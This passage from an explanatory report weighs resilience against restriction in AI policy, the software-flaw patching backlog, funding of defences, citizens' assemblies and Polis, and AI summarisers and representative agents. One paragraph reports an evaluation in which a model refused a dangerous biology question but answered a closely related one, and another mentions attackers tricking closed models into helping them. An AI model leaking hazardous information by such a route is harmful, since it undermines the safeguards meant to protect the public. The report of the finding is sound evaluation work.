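Altman says that, besides deploying iteratively, OpenAI has to make safe systems and continue its alignment research. He also expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". He therefore accepts in principle that there should be limits on what companies build, but he doesn't say who would decide that such a period had begun.

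### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue more directly for resilience over restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when laboratories improve their models quickly. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. These include licences for training large models, export controls and bans on open weights.

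Like Bernardi and colleagues, they object that restrictions get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread. A regulator would have to watch more and more computers, and a criminal group could ignore the licensing rules.

They also think the model is often the wrong place for a defence. A model asked for a persuasive email usually cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. An email filter can check the sender's address, the link in the message and thousands of similar messages, so it is much more likely to detect fraud.

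Narayanan and Kapoor's third objection is that restriction concentrates power. If only a few companies may supply advanced models, society depends heavily on those companies, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards can affect every product built on it. Resilience spreads defence across many organisations, so one failure does less damage. They recommend early-warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reporting, and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws. In a 2026 follow-up, they reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons and argue that AI safety may mostly require better ordinary policymaking.

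This case is much stronger for fraud than for biology. If a model writes a fraudulent email, a filter can still stop it, the recipient can ignore it and the bank can freeze the payment. There are fewer chances to stop a biological attack. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, but if a dangerous order gets through and someone releases a virus, the remaining defences are slow and expensive. The argument about missing context is also weaker for biology, since detailed instructions for making a virus spread more easily have few innocent uses outside specialist laboratories.

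Slow adoption can also hurt defenders. If hospitals and water companies take decades to reorganise around AI, they may take just as long to adopt AI defences, while a criminal group can start using AI with a few capable members and no formal purchasing process. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that large software companies do much of the defensive work and can update millions of machines at once. That applies to phones and web browsers, but much less to the controllers in water pumps. Their approach also needs competent public agencies, and they recognise in the follow-up that weak federal capacity in the United States undermines it.

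The deepest disagreement is over how powerful AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the measures they propose, such as encouraging open models and many competing developers, would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They oppose basing drastic policies on a risk they consider speculative. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years will object that society may not get a second chance to restrict it. Evidence about phishing or software flaws can't settle that dispute, because it comes from systems that people can still switch off.

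### Restricting access to buy time

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that even though restrictions will eventually fail, one that holds for six months could be worth having if defenders use that time well. The developer would first give a new model to defenders, who would look for weaknesses it could exploit and repair as many as they can before the developer releases it widely.

OpenAI already tries to build resilience by limiting who may have the technology. In May 2026 it introduced *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which gives vetted developers and American government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* reserves such access for institutions with the mission, expertise, governance and safeguards to use it responsibly.

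This looks like the tradeoff Altman foresaw when he wrote that OpenAI might give up some empowerment for more resilience. Ordinary users have less access so that defenders can get access first. This may well be a good tradeoff, but OpenAI decides who counts as a trusted defender, and a capable laboratory it has never heard of may have to wait with everyone else.

Delay also does little good unless somebody pays for the preparations. Six months will not produce a stockpile of masks if no government orders any. The delay also has to be long enough to put the particular defence in place. A company might repair a web browser in days, while a country might need years to replace the old equipment in its power stations.

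### Can defenders repair software before open models catch up?

Software security is the best current test of how fast defenders can adapt, because AI now finds flaws in large numbers. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports a critical review of this ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent of these 5,083 flaws had a recorded fix.

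How soon such abilities become hard to restrict depends partly on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. To fix 4,866 flaws in three months, maintainers would have to repair about 370 a week, even if no new reports arrived.

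The figures suggest that finding flaws has become easier than fixing them, and that a few months' head start may not be enough. They do not show that maintainers need years to catch up, because the ledger gives totals at one moment and does not record how long each flaw had been waiting. Many reports could have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws before anyone updated the ledger.

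The flaws also differ in importance. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded software flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. If that rate held for the 4,866 reported flaws, attackers would exploit about 68 of them. But maintainers don't know which 68, and the rate could rise once AI makes it easier to turn a flaw into a working attack.

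Three months may not be the right deadline either. Raschka's figure summarises performance on many kinds of task, and a model can be further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. Clearing the same backlog in six and a half months would require about 170 repairs a week. Defenders get even longer if a developer lets them use a model before its public release. But attackers may not need to wait for an open-weight model if they can trick a closed one into helping them.

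A software fix also protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated. A hospital that waits a month to test an update may therefore be in more danger during that month than before the flaw became known.

Well-funded defenders can move quickly. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. But many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to confirm that each reported flaw is real, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. AI can help with all of this, but somebody still has to take responsibility for the result. Zaremba's plan to support defenders who have less money therefore addresses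 a real bottleneck. Until those defenders can keep up, holding back the models that are best at finding flaws gives them more time.

### Who pays for the defences?

Critics of resilience object that it lets developers keep the revenue from stronger models while the public spends the time and money needed to prepare for them. For example, a volunteer may spend evenings checking AI-generated reports, and a hospital may have to hire more security staff because hacking has become cheaper.

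Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory shows how hard it can be to work out who is paying. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to models instead of cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Supplying credits probably costs the companies less than the credits' face value, so they are probably spending less than double the taxpayer's contribution. Credits also give the laboratory a reason to build its work around those companies' models. They can't pay for a building or a technician, but they do save money on models the laboratory would otherwise have to buy.

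Developers can reply that they are already paying a good deal. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. This commitment is the company's, separate from the Foundation's pledge. In August OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience, which share $1 million, according to Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. Developers can also argue that it is reasonable for taxpayers to fund some defences because the benefits extend beyond AI. For example, a system that detects engineered viruses will also detect natural ones.

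In its policy agenda, OpenAI goes beyond voluntary contributions and supports mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models, enforceable accountability for developers that fail in their safety duties, and a resilience plan across the whole American government. The evaluations would limit developers to some extent, but the public would presumably pay for most of the resilience plan. OpenAI also wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks, which would leave voters with fewer places to demand stricter rules.

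A government could make developers pay by taxing frontier models or holding developers liable for the harm they cause. If funding is voluntary, the companies and their foundations decide how much to give and which defences to fund. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of an interest in OpenAI, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation can therefore afford more defences when the company does well, but it also has a financial reason not to want the company held back. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's restructuring, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

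SecureBio had to consider this problem because it also evaluates OpenAI's models. Its evaluation team has its own leadership and budget, and the grant pays only for detection and does not restrict what SecureBio may publish. In April 2026, while the grant was pending, the team published concerns about OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On several tests the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then answered a closely related one, giving much of the same information. The prospect of a grant evidently did not stop SecureBio from criticising OpenAI, but it is harder to prevent a developer from citing such grants to justify a riskier release, even though detecting an outbreak within three days would not undo the harm from a model that helped someone start it.

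## How does a public-input process turn many opinions into a decision?

OpenAI decides which laboratories may use its biology model, and officials decide which defences against AI to fund. If the public is to help make such choices, somebody has to turn many conflicting opinions into one recommendation. Organisers set a question and invite people to answer it. The participants learn about the subject, discuss it and combine their views, usually by voting. Someone then writes up the result, and someone with authority responds to it. Any of these steps can go wrong, even if everyone means well.

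According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the radio station and a partner had reported that city staff in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and even draft policy. The council of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, then backed a "civic assembly" (also called a citizens' assembly) to recommend how the county should use AI.

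### Who sets the question

The organisers limited the assembly to AI in county services. Jessica Rhodes, a member, wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres and complained that the facilitators kept steering the group back to that topic. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran the assembly, replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

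A narrow question gives the council an answer it can act on, but asking how the county should use AI comes close to assuming that it will. Another member, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to stop the county from using AI altogether and came to see this as "completely not an option". The county already used AI tools, including licence-plate cameras and a program that suggests questions to its 911 operators. After seeing the list, one member asked why they were there at all.

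An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland had much more freedom because its members chose their own issues. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how this university centre brought 40 people together for four days in November 2025. They chose five issues, including jobs and copyright. But many of their proposals, such as a new federal office for AI, were addressed to authorities that had not asked for advice.

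### Who is invited, and who accepts

Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to addresses from voter and tax records, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It then drew a demographically balanced group from those who replied and offered them $500 and childcare.

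National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* lists 40 members, while KNKX counted 29, and neither explains the difference. If members dropped out, the assembly may have become less balanced. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that members of such assemblies often leave on or around the first day.

People invited by lottery can decline, so those who take part are not a random sample. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, examined an international database of randomly selected deliberative groups and found that a median of 4 percent of the people contacted were willing to take part.

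The organisers of Britain's 2020 climate assembly wrote to 30,000 households, which contained about 60,000 eligible people, and 1,715 people volunteered for 110 seats. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, calculated that people "not at all concerned" about climate change should have had six or seven seats. Only four volunteers fitted that description, so the group would have been underrepresented even if all four had been chosen.

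Balancing the draw corrects for uneven acceptance only on the traits that organisers measure. Suppose half of a county's residents worry about AI, and organisers invite 5,000 worried people and 5,000 others. If 6 percent of the worried people and 2 percent of the others accept, there will be 300 worried volunteers and 100 others. Even if the organisers fill 40 seats to match the census on age, sex and education, about 30 seats will go to worried people, as long as worry is equally common among volunteers of every age, sex and education level.

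Flanigan and colleagues propose estimating how likely each volunteer was to accept, then choosing volunteers with a probability inversely proportional to that estimate. In the invented county, each of the 100 others would be three times as likely to get a seat as each of the 300 worried people, which would restore the balance. But the method estimates acceptance from recorded traits, so organisers would have to ask volunteers about their worries and know how common such worries are in the county.

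The Swiss organisers sent 7,000 letters and got 734 completed questionnaires, and 177 of those respondents were willing to give up four days. People on the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) made up 11.2 percent of the respondents but 6.8 percent of those willing to take part. After balancing, they made up 8.1 percent of the assembly. These figures don't cover the roughly 6,300 people who never returned the questionnaire. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who knew little about AI, and those people might have had different views.

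### What members hear and how they discuss it

Members of the Snohomish assembly heard from professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from anyone who worked for the county. The county executive's office said this protected the assembly's independence, but several members wanted to question the people whose work they were writing rules for. Nate Nehring, a councilmember who had sponsored the assembly, had recommended sending IT staff.

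Organisers also shape the discussion through the exercises they choose. In one exercise, members played a person phoning 911 about a heart attack and an AI operator that did not recognise how serious it was. This makes one risk vivid, and members may give it too much weight unless another scene shows a caller waiting because every human operator is busy.

In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center organised the assembly, and one of its professors gave the introduction to AI. The members later asked for sustainable funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. On average, they also left with a more favourable view of AI. This does not prove that the organisers influenced them, since learning about a subject can change anyone's mind and survey respondents already trusted universities far more than technology companies. The members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but people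 who are new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker has left out.

Even with perfect speakers, a second assembly might have decided differently, because the course of a discussion depends on who happens to be in the room. Spada and Peixoto therefore argue that a single assembly, however large, cannot show what the whole population would decide after deliberating. To estimate that, organisers would have to run several independent assemblies and combine the results, which would be expensive, and difficult if each assembly wrote different proposals.

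### Who combines the views, writes the result and answers it

On the last day in Snohomish, members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80 percent to pass. Thirty-five passed, including recommendations that humans should always make final decisions and that staff should disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails. A recommendation that AI should assist employees instead of replacing a whole department or type of job failed with 79 percent. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes and needed 24.

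The usual argument for such a high threshold is that it leaves room for error. With 40 randomly chosen members, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so a proposal that 80 percent of them support probably has majority support among the public. The threshold can also limit bias from volunteering. In the invented county, a proposal liked only by worried people would get 75 percent and fail.

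But a high threshold favours whatever the authority is already doing. The failed recommendation would have told the county not to use AI to replace whole departments, and without it the county is freer to do so. The final report partly makes up for this by listing proposals that got between 50 and 80 percent as having "broad support", so the council can still see them.

The wording of the result also matters, and processes differ in who writes it. The Swiss members edited their proposals together on a large screen and approved the final text. In an online consultation, the organisers usually write the report, although some now have an AI system draft it.

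The Snohomish council had agreed in advance to receive the recommendations and respond to them, but it could still reject all 35. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) describes how the council received the work in July. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, the whole parliament is due to debate an assembly's proposals and then send them to a committee, according to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*. Nobody was required to respond to the Swiss assembly, whose members could only hope that its proposals would be "well received".

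### Four designs for the same question

Humans answer all 911 calls in Snohomish County. Suppose the county wanted to know whether an AI system should take calls when every operator is busy. It could choose among four designs.

| Design | Typical size | Typical duration | What the county would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | About 1,000 people | 10 to 20 minutes each | The share for and against |
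| Deliberative poll | A few hundred | A weekend | The shares before and after discussion |
| Citizens' assembly | About 40, often 100 or more for a national one | Several weekends | Written recommendations, perhaps with conditions such as a quick call back from a human |
| Open online consultation | About 330 | 11 days, but a few minutes each | Statements by participants and a map of who agrees with whom |

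A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points if the sample is random. Surveys are the best of the four methods for finding out what people think now, but many respondents may never have thought about the question. They also have to choose from the answers the pollster offers.

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people fills in a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and fills in the same questionnaire again. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. The organisers still write the questions, but this makes it easy to combine the results of several groups.

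An assembly can propose policies that a survey didn't ask about. When the Swiss survey asked about priorities for AI policy, protecting workers and preventing unemployment received only 9 percent of the answers. The assembly made work one of its five issues and proposed taxing AI providers that cause lasting job losses, an idea that was not in the questionnaire. Its proposal does not show that most Swiss people would support the tax.

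The online consultation is cheap, but it gives the weakest evidence about the population as a whole because anyone with the link can usually take part. The figures in the table come from *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 consultations on Polis, the best-known software for this purpose. Organisers can also use Polis with a survey company's balanced sample, in which case the software only combines the votes.

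### How Polis maps opinions

In a Polis consultation, participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on, but cannot reply to anyone directly. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software analyses the votes:

1. It puts them in a table, or matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone has not voted on a statement, the software fills the gap with the average of the votes that others cast on it. It leaves out people who have cast fewer than seven votes.
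2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the two directions in which participants' votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. It divides the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that best keeps people close to their own group and far from the others.

Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to consult people on how to regulate Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and the analysis covered 1,238 of them and 98 statements after moderation and the seven-vote rule. The software found one group in favour of Uber and one against. But both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance, which gave the government a point of agreement to work from. The map is a large simplification, because its two dimensions captured only about 28 percent of the variation in the votes.

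The organisers have a good deal of influence. They write the opening statements, a median of 23 in Gelauff's sample, and can reject statements that participants submit. The software does not tell participants whether the organisers accepted their statements. In consultations where new statements kept coming, the median participant voted on only about 15 percent of the available statements, so it matters which ones people see.

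Polis chooses which statement to show next by a weighted lottery that favours statements that are new, separate the groups, or win agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to be shown next as one that everyone disagreed with, if they separate the groups equally well. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug made all statements equally likely to be shown, so a consultation run in that period could have worked differently from one run at another time with the same settings.

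The groups on the map are less reliable than they look. Polis updates them as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the final grouping depends partly on the order of events. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the published votes. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, he got a different number in 42 of 112 consultations. The software also always looks for at least two groups, even if everyone broadly agrees.

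### Group-aware consensus

Polis can rank statements by a measure called group-aware consensus. For each group, Polis divides the number of agreements plus one by the number of votes plus two, then multiplies the results for all the groups. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score. The added one and two prevent a few votes from producing an extreme result. For example, a group with a single vote, an agreement, gets about 67 percent instead of 100 percent.

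Suppose a consultation has one group of 100 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Group of 100 | Group of 20 | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80 agree | 10 agree | 75% | 81/102 × 11/22 ≈ 0.40 |
| Statement B | 70 agree | 14 agree | 70% | 71/102 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

B ranks first, although more people support A. The measure favours statements that are at least fairly popular in every group. It gives each person in the small group more weight, which protects a minority from being outvoted every time. One more agreement with A from the group of 20 would raise A's score about seven times as much as one more from the group of 100.

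Whether the small group deserves this extra weight depends on who is in it. It could be taxi drivers whose jobs are at stake, or 20 people who happened to hear about the consultation and vote alike. The software uses only the votes, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

A list of the highest-scoring statements also leaves out serious disagreements. If 95 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other support a statement, it scores only about 0.1, yet this may be the dispute officials most need to settle. Polis does show which statements divide the groups, so this information is left out only if organisers report just the highest-scoring statements.

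The score doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who mildly likes a proposal counts as much as someone whose livelihood depends on it. Small and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting participants mark the statements that matter most to them.

Vague statements tend to win broad support, because people can agree with them while meaning different things. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to gather rules for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the resulting principles. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and another is to choose the one that is "most acceptable". Hardly anyone would vote against these, but people on opposite sides of the abortion debate would disagree about which answer was acceptable.

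The organisers also had to decide how high a statement must score to be included. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they chose enough statements to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, which made the two constitutions easier to compare. This put the cut-off at 0.723, a score two groups would reach if about 85 percent of each agreed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" threshold. A shorter existing constitution would have led to a higher cut-off.

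The researchers made a similar choice when they removed statements as irrelevant. For example, they left out a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. This was sensible for a training experiment, but it limited the public's rules to what Anthropic's method could put into practice.

### Why no rule is neutral

Counting all votes equally would put A first. Like group-aware consensus, this isn't neutral, because it allows a large group to outvote a small one on every statement. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares methods on five democratic aims: overall welfare, proportional representation, consensus, coverage of different views and avoiding repetition. Its consensus measure scores each statement by its support in the group that likes it least, so it would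 rank B, with at least 70 percent support in each group, above A, with only 50 percent in one. A measure of total support would rank A first, and mathematics can't settle which aim matters more.

There is also a more general obstacle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered voters who each rank three or more options. He proved that no rule can always turn their rankings into a collective one while meeting these conditions:

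- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

Participants in Polis do not rank statements, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But group-aware consensus has the kind of problem the second condition is meant to rule out. Suppose the moderator removes some other statements, and the software now sorts the same 120 people into two groups of 60. If 45 people in each group support A and 42 in each support B, the totals are still 90 and 84. But A now scores (46/62)² ≈ 0.55 and B scores (43/62)² ≈ 0.48, so A ranks first even though nobody has changed their vote on either statement.

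Experiments can show how people react to different rules. Gelauff cites a randomised trial on a nationally representative sample, in which participants felt better represented by a summary from another voting method than by the one from Polis. But feeling represented is only one possible aim, and a method that does well on it could still overlook a small group. Organisers have to choose between such aims, but publishing the rule before voting starts prevents them from picking whichever rule gives the answer they wanted.

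## Can AI systems summarise people's views or speak for them?

Polis sorts people by their votes but can't analyse the reasons they give, so organisers have begun to use language models for this. Suppose 1,000 residents of a county each write a paragraph on whether AI should answer some 911 calls. A model could act as a summariser of their paragraphs. It could act as a mediator, drafting a statement that most of them might accept and revising it when they object. Or it could act as a representative, arguing in a meeting on behalf of an absent resident.

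Mistakes are easiest to catch when an AI system summarises people's views, because anyone can compare the summary with the original text. An AI system that speaks for a resident may make arguments the resident never made, and nobody will notice unless the resident reads the transcript.

### Summaries and the views they leave out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which 3,000 Americans wrote opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, and five AI models summarised them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary, including on how well it represented that opinion. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to predict how a given person would rate a given summary, then used its predictions to compare 18 language models.

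The 18 models scored between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality of summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Those who said yes were represented less well by the summaries, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The summaries also did worse on opinions that software had picked out as unusual, such as the view that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002. These figures are rough, since the predicted ratings correlated at only about 0.48 with real people's. But a gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference in overall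 score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how a summary can omit important views. Of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 are about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary puts them in a general category called "community impact". Such a summary could be accurate about 98 percent of the comments and still leave out what officials most needed to hear.

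One way to protect such a group is to write several statements instead of one summary, with a rule for which groups must get one. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) reduced the opinions of 100 people to five statements this way. A language model writes new statements and predicts who would agree with each, and a voting rule picks the final five. The rule builds on a standard called justified representation. Each of the five statements corresponds to 20 people, so if any 20 people would all agree with some possible statement, at least one of them must agree with a statement in the final five.

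*Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the guarantee assumes the model answers its queries perfectly. The guarantee also depends on the number of statements. The 200 people worried about the immigrant neighbourhood would be covered only if the list had at least 50 statements, because 10,000 divided by 50 is 200.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, each of which took about 15 minutes:

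1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show.
4. The participants rank these drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those.

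The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six, choosing one member of each group at random to mediate. Mediators had some training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest advantage over amateurs, who also had no criticisms to work from. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to summarise the opinions fairly or include the minority's view.

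The criticisms did help. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. Groups also ended up less divided, which didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions. The revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group, but support for the majority's position still grew within the groups.

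*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that searching for the most agreeable statement may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. A statement that everyone can endorse may leave out the dispute that officials most need to settle, as may a list of the most popular statements on Polis.

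The system's developers have since considered using it with much larger groups. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that a statement written for thousands of people could be short and bland, and that people already find it hard to check a statement based on 1,000 opinions. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

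This would make errors easier to find, but it could filter out a minority view early. If 200 of the 1,000 residents share an objection and organisers spread them evenly, there will be two at every table. If each table's statement omits the objection, none of the clusters will consider it. Some people may not want an AI mediator at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that certain groups can be much less willing to accept one.

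### Agents that argue for absent people

The Habermas Machine requires every participant to write, read and vote. A representative agent takes less of people's effort because it can interview a person and then take part on their behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments on such agents. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind.

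The study began with simulated people, whose life stories a language model had written. In 1,000 discussions, agents representing these characters drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. The representatives agreed too easily, with every discussion ending at the earliest possible round and 916 of the 1,000 sets of rules requiring human approval for some kind of action.

The researchers therefore switched to a task with real conflict, in which five agents had to divide a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities were requiring consent before companies use personal data, limiting government surveillance, using as little data as possible, and giving people control of their data and payment for its use. The team kept 5,947 of the 6,000 discussions it started and dropped the rest because models had refused to discuss biological research.

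They measured influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one each simulated person wanted. They added up the differences between the two budgets, halved the total and subtracted it from 100. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group chose 25 percent for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80 points.

Each agent received randomly chosen instructions. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or stated their person's preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than giving them accurately. Speaking later also helped, but relying on logic rather than personal stories made no difference.

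An agent's influence also depended on its underlying model. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on any of the four other models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. If people bring their own agents, someone with a better model could get a larger say.

A repeat of the experiment using only Google's Gemini models shows how much an agent's instructions matter. The final budget's similarity to what a simulated person wanted averaged 75.0 points if their agent had taken part and 68.8 if it had not, a difference of about 6.2 points. Each additional ten words per message raised the score by 0.36 points, so telling an agent to write 100 words instead of 5 could add about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from having an agent at all. Changing an agent from the most cooperative setting to the least would add about 3.1.

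If everybody gave the same instructions, the advantage would presumably disappear, and the discussion would be longer and less cooperative. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but a limit on words would deal more directly with the problem they found.

### What people thought of their agents

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans for a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers had published their hypotheses in advance. Each participant tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order:

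- In *direct discussion*, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- With *pluralistic agents*, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated for them.
- With a *single AI*, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself, also taking into account four simulated interviews.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average ratings were 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI.

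The paper reports that agents recovered 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in fairness. At 0 percent, people would have rated the agents no higher than the single AI, and at 100 percent they would have rated them as highly as direct discussion. The 68 percent matches one satisfaction questionnaire, on which agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it (0.26 / 0.38 ≈ 0.68). The study's two other measures of satisfaction were less favourable to the agents.

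| Measure | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

(The rounded fairness scores give 83 percent, but the paper reports 82.) The remaining difference in fairness between agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance.

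In the study's "direct" discussions, one person talked with four AI agents, and one participant complained that it was difficult to keep up with "the AI bots". The study therefore can't show how close agents come to a citizens' assembly, where people talk to each other. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but they had not experienced such a discussion in the study.

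The fairness result also measures only how fair the process seemed to participants. They could not see whether the agents that wrote the most had got their way, so a process could score well and still have the unequal influence found in the simulations. Participants with less cooperative agents viewed being represented more favourably, relative to direct discussion. A company that designed agents to satisfy their users might therefore make all of them less cooperative, although 80 percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

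### Do models narrow the range of views?

Even an agent with neutral instructions may lean towards its model's usual answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the values in models' answers with those people prefer. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers to everyday chatbot requests. Some answers reflected traditional or religious values and others secular ones. Some emphasised economic and physical security and others individual self-expression.

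People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when the researchers gave the same requests to 21 models in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41 percent of people had preferences within the range of the models' answers. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional values.

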